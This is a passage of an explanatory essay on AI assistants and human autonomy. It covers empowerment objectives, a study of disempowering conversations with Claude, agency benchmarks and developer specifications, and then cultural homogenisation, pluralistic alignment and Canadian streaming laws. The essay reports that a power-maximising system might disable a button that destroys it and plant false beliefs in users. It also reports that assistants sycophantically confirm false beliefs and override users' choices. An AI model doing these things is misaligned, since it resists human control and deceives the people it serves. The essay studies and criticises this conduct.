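group power = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × person's power)

The parameter ξ sets how strongly the objective protects the people with the least power. It matters, for example, when an assistant could give Ana and Chloe 1,024 options each by removing one of Ben's last two.

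| | Group power, ξ = 1 | Group power, ξ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All three have two options | −0.58 | 0.42 |
| Ana and Chloe have 1,024 options, Ben has one | just below 0 | just below 0 |

The assistant would let Ben keep his choice with ξ at 2, but would take it away with ξ at 1, the value chosen in the 2025 paper. Heitzig and Potham prove that if k is at most 2^ξ − 1, no gain to k other people who start with two options each can outweigh the loss of someone's last choice. With ξ at 1, this protects Ben against a gain to one other person, while protecting him against gains to a million people would take a ξ of about 20. A designer who wants to guarantee everyone a minimum of choice therefore has to set ξ according to the size of the population, or make the minimum a constraint.

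Even with a well-chosen ξ, it is unclear whom the assistant works for. If Ben's landlord asks for help evicting him, the landlord would gain some options and Ben would lose more important ones, so the assistant might refuse. Refusing may be right, but the assistant would be weighing the landlord's power against Ben's by a formula the landlord never agreed to. Heitzig and Potham leave for future work how to account for one person's ability to affect another's power.

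### When more choice is worse

In the 2005 formula, an extra reliable option always helps. Real people make more mistakes with long lists, so Heitzig and Potham include a model of human error. In this model, one person's results would be as follows.

| Options | Chance of picking the one she wants | Power with errors | Power without errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 | 2.58 |
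| 20 | 28% | 0.65 | 4.32 |
| 100 | 7% | −1.05 | 6.64 |

An assistant with this objective would offer the user about six options. It would also ask someone who gives the wrong command one time in ten to confirm an order once before carrying it out. Both results seem sensible, but they depend on the system's estimate of how often the user makes mistakes. If the estimate is too high, the assistant will hide options the user could have handled.

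Heitzig and Potham also expect that such a system would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroys it, because its users would permanently lose its help. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them reach their goals, for instance by making each member of a group expect the others to cooperate. They note that the system would do these things only when doing so raises human power as the formula measures it, and they leave open whether such behavior is undesirable. But a machine shouldn't take away a person's choice to stop depending on it, and people who are deceived into cooperating lack the understanding that autonomy requires. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for false beliefs about other people, which would address the deception directly.

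People also sometimes want to make fewer decisions. After a long week, Ana might want her assistant to pick the film and book it. Adding a "you choose" button to her four options would not raise her empowerment under the 2005 formula, because the button leads only to outcomes she could already reach. The formula does not count the relief of not having to decide. An assistant could respect her wish by picking the film and making the booking easy to cancel, but designers would have to add that rule to the formula.

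### What 1.5 million conversations show

Options are only one part of autonomy. An assistant that wrongly convinces someone that her boyfriend is cheating leaves her with less control over her life, even if it then offers her fifty ways to confront him. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) looked for this kind of problem in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They count people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A conversation has "disempowerment potential" if it could lead to one of these.

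| Potential for | What happens in the conversation | A severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant supports false or unfounded beliefs | It confirms that agents are following the user |
| Value judgement distortion | The user leaves moral judgements to the assistant | She asks for verdicts on her partner and accepts them without thinking them through |
| Action distortion | The user leaves personal decisions or actions to the assistant | She sends message after message that it has scripted, timing included |

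Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%).

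Users usually proposed the false beliefs themselves and looked for confirmation. Claude enthusiastically agreed, and the users built on its answers. For value judgements and actions, most users likewise asked Claude for a verdict or a script.

These figures measure the potential for disempowerment rather than actual harm, because a transcript rarely shows what someone's values are. A woman who has Claude script all her messages to her boyfriend could get a severe rating even if every message expresses exactly what she feels. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a doctor's influence over a patient, which creates the same potential but usually serves the patient well. They also stress that deferring to someone is not disempowering in itself.

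Sharma and colleagues searched separately for signs of actual harm, such as acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Some people who had sent messages drafted by Claude later told it things like "it wasn't me". The researchers think the true rates are probably higher, since few people return to tell a chatbot that they regret following its advice. But the rates could also be too high, because another Claude model rated the conversations and could have made errors. If it wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 5,000, those errors would produce a rate of 0.02%, which is higher than the rate found for distorted actions.

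When users rated conversations with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which users had apparently come to believe something false. Conversations with signs of regret got a lower share. These ratings have the same weakness as final reward in Bob's case, because people judge an influence after it has already affected them.

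The ratings don't prove that people prefer to be disempowered. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious reply. Someone who asked for a message may have given a high rating because the message was good. Still, training an assistant on such ratings could reward it for agreeing too readily. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which developers use in training to predict which answers people will prefer. Choosing the answers it scored highest didn't clearly change how common disempowering answers were on 360 prompts written to invite them.

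### Testing assistants for agency

Researchers can study assistants more directly by giving them all the same requests. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours that they think support human agency, using 500 requests per behaviour. Language models wrote the requests and graded the answers.

| Behaviour | What a good answer does | Average score |
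|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for crucial missing information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Accepts an unusual value the user holds | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false claim the user has mentioned in passing | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Helps a student without giving away the answer | 33.5% |
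| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become the user's partner or personal adviser | 33.0% |

Anthropic's models scored highest overall but had the lowest average of any developer on avoiding value manipulation (25.1%). Anthropic averaged 59.5% on deferring important decisions, while xAI averaged 17.8%. The typical answer on that test expressed some hesitation but still recommended what to do.

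All 25 models are now outdated, as the developers of the newest ones (GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude 4.1 Opus) have since released several more capable models. The scores are still useful evidence of how quickly such behaviour can change, sometimes for the worse. Twelve of the older models scored under 10% on asking clarifying questions, while the newest scored between 62% and 81%. On social boundaries, the Claude 3.5 models scored about 90% and the Claude 4 models between 12% and 24%.

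Some of the tests rest on a debatable view of agency. To measure value manipulation, the researchers described users with odd priorities, such as a love of palindromes, who had to choose between that priority and something like money. If a user wants to take a lower salary because the figure is a palindrome, an assistant that mentions the lost income once and then helps arguably treats him with more respect than one that says nothing. In the test on important decisions, an assistant loses marks for making a choice that the user explicitly asked it to make. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that people will disagree about such cases, and they ask developers not to treat the scores as targets. Each test also covers only one reply, whereas many of the worst cases in Sharma's study developed over dozens of exchanges.

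### What developers ask of their assistants

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how their assistants should behave. Anthropic's main one is a constitution that it uses in training. The January 2026 version, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), says that Claude should protect people's ability to reason for themselves. Claude should offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views, and encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. On contested political questions, it should generally keep its opinions to itself, but it should not pretend the evidence is balanced when it isn't.

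*Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, describes a similar aim. Under the heading "Seek the truth together", it says that assistants should help users make their own decisions, avoid steering them with an agenda, and be objective by default.

The two companies differ more in how they present these principles than in the principles themselves. OpenAI organises the Model Spec around a chain of command, in which its own rules come first, then the instructions of developers who build on its models, then those of users. Developers and users can override most of the guidelines. This gives users more control. For example, someone preparing for a debate can ask for one side of the argument. But people using a developer's product may not know which defaults the developer has changed. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) puts more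 weight on explaining the reasons for its guidance.

Neither document guarantees anything about behaviour. Anthropic warns that Claude's answers may not always live up to the constitution, and HumanAgencyBench tested only models released before that version of the constitution. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany objects that the constitution reveals little about how Anthropic uses it in training. Shany also points to a possible conflict between Claude's expected loyalty to Anthropic and its commitment to helping people find trustworthy information. The conflict would be sharpest when a user asks about something that involves Anthropic, for example whether to support a law the company opposes.

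People seldom ask an assistant how to vote. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for, compared with 0.51% that concerned elections or voting. More often, people asked for information, such as where a candidate stood on an issue. Those users made the decision themselves, but Claude still chose which of the candidate's positions to mention and how to describe them.

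## Cultural diversity when many people use the same system

How an assistant describes a political candidate matters more when millions of people get the same description, and so do less political choices, such as how it begins a letter. The concern is homogenisation, a fall in the variety of what different people produce, see or think. This can happen even when the assistant helps everyone who uses it.

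Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each write a wedding speech. Ana's is funny but rambles, Ben's is moving but too long, and Chloe's is built around her grandmother's favourite proverb. The same AI assistant turns each into a tidy speech with a joke, a memory and a toast. Each audience may well prefer the tidy version, and only someone who goes to all three weddings will notice that the speeches have become more alike.

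Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) review evidence of this pattern in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*. In one experiment, people who used ChatGPT produced more ideas than people working alone, and more detailed ones, but their ideas were more similar in meaning.

### Where the sameness comes from

Most language models learn from similar collections of text, in which English and the views of richer countries are heavily overrepresented. They learn to predict the next word, which favours common phrases over rare ones. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that models would lose variety even if their training text mirrored the world perfectly, because they concentrate on its most frequent patterns. When asked for a love story about a nurse, Claude 3.5 Haiku usually made the nurse a woman with a male partner. Even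 when the story began with a nurse "and his partner", the model sometimes changed the plot to make the nurse female.

Developers then tune the model towards answers that people rate highly. If 60% of raters prefer a formal letter and 40% prefer a chatty one, a model that always gives the more popular kind will write everyone a formal letter. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object that fitting a model to average preferences treats disagreement between people as noise.

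The last source of sameness is the users, who accept suggestions that are good enough and may come to write that way themselves.

### Indian and American writers

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested how AI suggestions affect writers from different cultures. They recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all of whom had always lived in one country. Each wrote four short pieces in English: one each on a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. A randomly chosen 65 of them saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed.

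| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between Indian and American pieces (maximum 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| How often software identified the writer's country | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| The same, for the emails only | 82.9% | 60% |
| Average time per piece, Indians | 278 seconds | 180 seconds |
| Average time per piece, Americans | 232 seconds | 161 seconds |

The email result is the most striking because a request for leave contains few obvious clues, such as the name of a dish. For emails written with AI, the software did little better than always guessing "Indian", which would have been right 55% of the time.

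Two groups that copy from one source will become more alike even if the source belongs to neither culture. To measure how much each group had shifted towards the other, Agarwal and colleagues compared people who used AI with people from the other country who didn't. With AI, Indians' writing became more similar to unaided Americans' by 0.22 standard deviations, while Americans' writing became more similar to unaided Indians' by only 0.12. Both effects are small, and the statistical tests treated thousands of pairs of essays by the same 118 people as independent, so the results are less certain than the reported p-values imply.

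The essays also changed in ways that averages don't measure. Indians writing about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi, while those using AI wrote more about sweets, gifts and family gatherings. The model's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi. No Indian chose sushi without AI, but sushi appeared in three of the essays written with AI.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the suggestions helped Americans more, but this is true only of the speed gained per accepted suggestion. Overall, both groups saved about a third of their time. Participants earned $2 for the whole task, which gave them a reason to accept any suggestion that finished the sentence. They might be more selective in a letter to a friend, and current assistants may suggest different text than GPT-4o did.

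### Which topics disappear

A measure of similarity doesn't show which topics have been lost. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) looked for the missing topics in the models' own output. They asked eight families of open models for the best solution to the climate crisis, using 64 wordings of the question and collecting 50 answers to each. They then compared each family's base model, which has only learned to predict text, with versions that developers had tuned to be useful.

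The tuned models mentioned renewable energy much more often, but mentioned social and political change and alternatives to the present economic system less often. A second test, on poverty and homelessness, showed a similar narrowing, with more mentions of universal basic income and fewer of reforming landlords' practices. Since the model families tended to change in the same direction, a user who switched to another company's model would not necessarily hear about the missing options.

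Peter and colleagues describe renewable energy as about 44.7 times more likely to appear in answers from large tuned models, but that figure is an odds ratio. If a base model mentioned renewable energy in 10% of answers, an odds ratio of 44.7 would mean that the tuned model mentioned it in 83%, about eight times as often.

Many of the prompts asked for one "concrete" solution in a single sentence. Tuned models follow instructions more closely, so they may have left out broad social change partly because it seemed too vague. Someone who asked for ten options might get a wider selection. Asking four newer models to brainstorm first recovered some variety, and a model trained specially on climate questions kept more variety. The narrowing was also uneven, as tuning made the older models less likely to mention nuclear power, but the newer ones mentioned it often.

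### A model of monoculture

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, work out what might happen after many rounds of such influence. They represent a person's style by how often they use each of a set of features, such as particular words or sentence structures. At each step,

new style = (1 − α) × current style + α × [(1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × assistant's style]

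Here α is how quickly the person adapts, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how far they conform to the assistant. If the assistant never changes, the person ends up at the mixture in square brackets. The value of α affects only how long this takes.

Suppose Ana likes to put a regional expression in 80% of her emails and Ben likes to put one in 20% of his. Both have a λ of 0.5. The results depend on what the assistant learns from.

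| Assistant | Ana ends at | Ben ends at | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Shared, fixed at 10% | 45% | 15% | 30 points |
| Shared, retrained equally on both | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| Shared, retrained 90% on Ana's writing | 77% | 47% | 30 points |
| Personal, two-thirds of feedback from its own user | 72.5% | 27.5% | 45 points |
| Personal, all feedback from its own user | 80% | 20% | 60 points |

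If everyone conforms equally to a shared assistant, retraining it on what they write doesn't change the average difference between their styles, but it does change the style they converge towards. When most of the training text is Ana's, she hardly changes, while Ben more than doubles his use of regional expressions. A minority can therefore lose much more of its style than the majority does, even though the average difference between people stays the same.

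Personalisation preserves more of the gap. The share that survives is

(1 − λ) / (1 − ρλ)

where ρ is the proportion of the assistant's feedback that comes from its own user. If ρ is zero, the "personal" assistants all learn the same thing, and personalisation achieves nothing. It also achieves little when people copy nearly everything and the feedback is only partly their own. With λ at 0.95 and ρ at two-thirds, the gap between Ana and Ben shrinks from 60 points to about 8.

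People may also conform more than is good for them as a group. Thejaswi and colleagues let each person weigh the reward for writing in the standard style (b) against the cost of not sounding like themselves (c) and the value of being different from others (θ). If everyone has the same values and b is more than twice θ,

conformity people choose = (b − θ) / (b − θ + c)

conformity that would be best for the group = (b − 2θ) / (b − 2θ + c)

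With b at 3 and the other parameters at 1, people choose to conform by two-thirds, although everyone would be better off at a half, where diversity by the model's measure would be 2.25 times as high. They conform too much because each person overlooks that giving up their own style also makes everyone else stand out less. If nobody values being different (θ = 0), the problem disappears, and convergence is just useful standardisation, like agreeing on spelling.

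The researchers tested these results only on simulated writers. The model leaves out books, colleagues and everything else that influences how people write. Its most optimistic result depends on everyone's preferred style staying fixed. If months of suggestions changed what Ben wanted to sound like, an assistant that learned faithfully from him would preserve the new taste. The model also covers only style, and people who write in the same style can still hold different views.

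### From text to thought

The evidence that AI changes text is fairly strong. Besides the experiments, Sourati and colleagues cite studies finding that writing on Reddit and in scientific journals has become less varied in style. Those trends are weaker evidence than the experiments, since writing on websites and in journals also changes for other reasons.

It is much less certain that people are coming to think alike. Someone who accepts "sushi" to finish a paid task may still prefer biryani. The best evidence of a deeper effect comes from an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, in which people wrote with an assistant designed to favour one side. Their answers to a later survey shifted toward that side. This shows that writing with a model can affect opinions, at least briefly, but ordinary assistants are not usually built to push a view.

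Sourati and colleagues also worry about diversity in how people reason. They cite research in which Native American children from the Menominee tribe often grouped animals by ecological relationships, such as a shared habitat, while European-American children tended to group them by biological category. An assistant that always explained animals by category might gradually make grouping by ecological relationship less familiar. Nobody has shown that this is happening, and Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that the field lacks studies that follow people's reasoning over time.

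### Reasons to value cultural diversity

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people need to see different "experiments of living", because nobody knows in advance which ways of life are good. If every family made the same arrangements for old age, they would find it hard to tell whether another arrangement was better. Variety matters in this argument because people learn from it, so not every culture has to survive. Mill thought that Bretons gained by being absorbed into French culture.

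Another argument is that varied groups solve problems better. In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem stating that, under certain conditions, a randomly chosen group outperforms a group of the best individuals. Suppose a task has ten obstacles, and the best solver can get past the first seven. A team of people just like her would also get stuck at the eighth. Three weaker solvers might finish if one can handle obstacles 1 to 4, another 5 to 8, and the third the last two.

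The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the assumptions of Hong and Page's theorem nearly contain its conclusion. One assumption is that someone in the pool can improve any solution that falls short of the best one, so a large enough random group will almost certainly include everyone it needs. Thompson also argued that their simulations showed a benefit of randomness, not diversity. The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in 2019 with simulations in which diversity did explain the better results.

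The theorem proves less than people often claim, but the example of the ten obstacles still holds. The benefit of diversity depends on whether people have different methods and can recognise a better answer when they see one. By that standard, losing the Menominee children's way of grouping animals would matter more than losing a regional greeting.

Communities also have claims that don't depend on their usefulness to others. *Commonality in Recommender Systems* (Ferraro, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023) draws on the idea of cultural citizenship, which includes a right to be present in a society's culture, to be represented with dignity, and to maintain and pass on a distinct identity. The philosopher Will Kymlicka connects such claims to autonomy, since a person's culture supplies many of the options they choose between and gives those options meaning.

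### Whose culture, and who chooses

Protecting a culture can mean overriding what its members want. Suppose an Indian applicant wants her covering letter to sound American because the job is in Chicago. An assistant that kept adding Indian phrases would be steering her, possibly because of a stereotype. Members of a culture also disagree with each other, and those with the most power usually decide what counts as tradition. The political theorist Susan Moller Okin warned that group rights can strengthen men's control over women. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that many people live well on a mixture of cultures and don't need any one of them to stay intact.

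Kymlicka answers by distinguishing between protecting a group from outside pressure and letting it restrict its own members. Making an assistant work well in Breton protects the group, while forbidding Breton speakers to use French restricts its members. This distinction deals with the clearest cases, but it doesn't help when resources are limited, because money spent on a Breton assistant can't be spent on something else that Breton speakers might prefer.

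Another answer draws on the monoculture model. If people conform more than they would like because everyone else is conforming, making it easier for all of them to keep their own style can serve their wishes. This may not be true of a particular community, so somebody would have to ask its members. The objection also applies to the present defaults, since an assistant that suggests Christmas to someone about to write about Diwali isn't deferring to his choice either.

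### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment means designing AI systems to serve people with differing values and perspectives. Sorensen and colleagues define three forms, the first named after the "Overton window", a political science term for the range of ideas the public considers acceptable. Suppose someone asks whether an adult daughter should move home to look after her father, and in her country 60% of people would say yes, 30% would say it depends, and 10% would say no.

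| Form | What one person gets | Variety across people who ask | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | All three answers, with reasons | Low, since everyone gets much the same list | Someone has to decide which answers are reasonable |
| Steerable | An answer from the perspective she asks for | Depends on what people ask for | The model may give a stereotype of that perspective |
| Distributional | Usually one answer: yes 60% of the time, and so on | Matches the country | Someone has to choose the population |

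The Overton form suits advice best, because the daughter can compare the reasons. But it can create false balance by giving a weak answer as much space as a strong one, so Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to answer in the Overton form. An earlier method needed several models and another to summarise their answers.

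Steering a system lets people keep a perspective that its default output would leave out. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as a form of steering. But Sourati and colleagues report that models told to speak for a group often give only its average opinion, and sometimes an outsider's caricature of the group. A user who always asked for her own group's perspective would also learn little from other perspectives.

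The distributional form preserves variety across the population, but it would be an odd way to advise the daughter, because her answer would depend on chance. Sorensen and colleagues recommend it mainly for simulating populations, for example when testing a survey. They also present early evidence that the usual tuning makes models worse at matching a population's spread of answers.

### Commonality

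Recommenders also spread culture, and Ferraro and colleagues argue that evaluating them one user at a time misses this effect. Their metric, commonality, measures how much a recommender familiarises a whole population with chosen categories of work, such as films by directors from an under-represented group. The idea comes from public service broadcasters, which try to address everyone and to reflect the diversity of their society.

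Suppose a service has 1,000 viewers. One recommender shows ten films by Inuit directors to each of the 500 people most likely to enjoy them, and none to the rest. Another shows five to everybody. The average viewer sees five either way, but only the second makes the films part of a shared culture. The second therefore scores higher on commonality, even if the first would get more clicks. The RADio measure of fragmentation also compares users' lists, but it isn't specific to any category.

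In tests on data about films, music and books, commonality captured something that existing measures of accuracy, diversity and fairness did not. The score depends on who picks the categories. Ferraro and colleagues want human editors who answer to a wider community to pick them, which makes the value judgement visible but does not remove it. A high score could also hide concentration if every user is shown the same five films by Inuit directors and other Inuit directors gain nothing.

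### Discoverability laws in Canada and Quebec

Some governments want to make such goals compulsory, including discoverability, which means that people are likely to come across a work without already knowing its name. Canada's Online Streaming Act of 2023 requires online streamers to "clearly promote and recommend Canadian programming" in English, French and Indigenous languages (quoted in Karadeglija, 2026, *The CRTC will go ahead with Cancon rules the U.S. opposes*).

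The federal broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, still has to decide what this means in practice. The rules contributed to the collapse of trade talks with the United States in August 2026. Days later the CRTC said it would go ahead with the rules, but it was still finalising the dates of its proceedings (Karadeglija, 2026, *CRTC to go ahead with implementing Cancon streaming rules U.S. opposes*). The law may also change. *Canada's Government To Adjust Online Streaming Act* (Matabalan, 2026) reported in July that the government planned to adjust it.

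Quebec passed its own law, Bill 109, in December 2025 with support from all parties. Streaming services will have to register and offer interfaces that users can easily set to French (Geist, 2026, *Why Ottawa Will Likely Join the U.S. in Opposing the Quebec Online*). The government may also regulate the presence, proportion, promotion and discoverability of original French-language works. As of late August 2026, the law was not in force because the province still had to set up an oversight office and write the regulations. During the September election campaign, the Parti Québécois said it would aim to require 30% French-language content on large platforms (Plante, 2026, *Le PQ viserait à imposer 30 % de contenu francophone aux grandes plateformes*).

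Geist, a law professor, considers Bill 109 unconstitutional because broadcasting is a federal matter, and expects the federal government to support a legal challenge. Geist also argues that a required proportion works as a quota and would leave viewers with fewer English-language titles. For example, a service with 100 French titles and 900 English ones could reach 30% French by adding 286 French titles or by removing 667 English ones, and removal may well be cheaper.

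A prominence rule avoids that problem because it changes which titles viewers see first and leaves the rest in the catalogue. It also does more to help people find French works, since a service could meet a 30% catalogue quota with films its recommender never shows. But it steers viewers more directly. Someone opening the app in Montreal would see a row of titles that the law had helped to choose, and her freedom to ignore it would depend on whether she could scroll past it, switch it off, or find the English film she came for.
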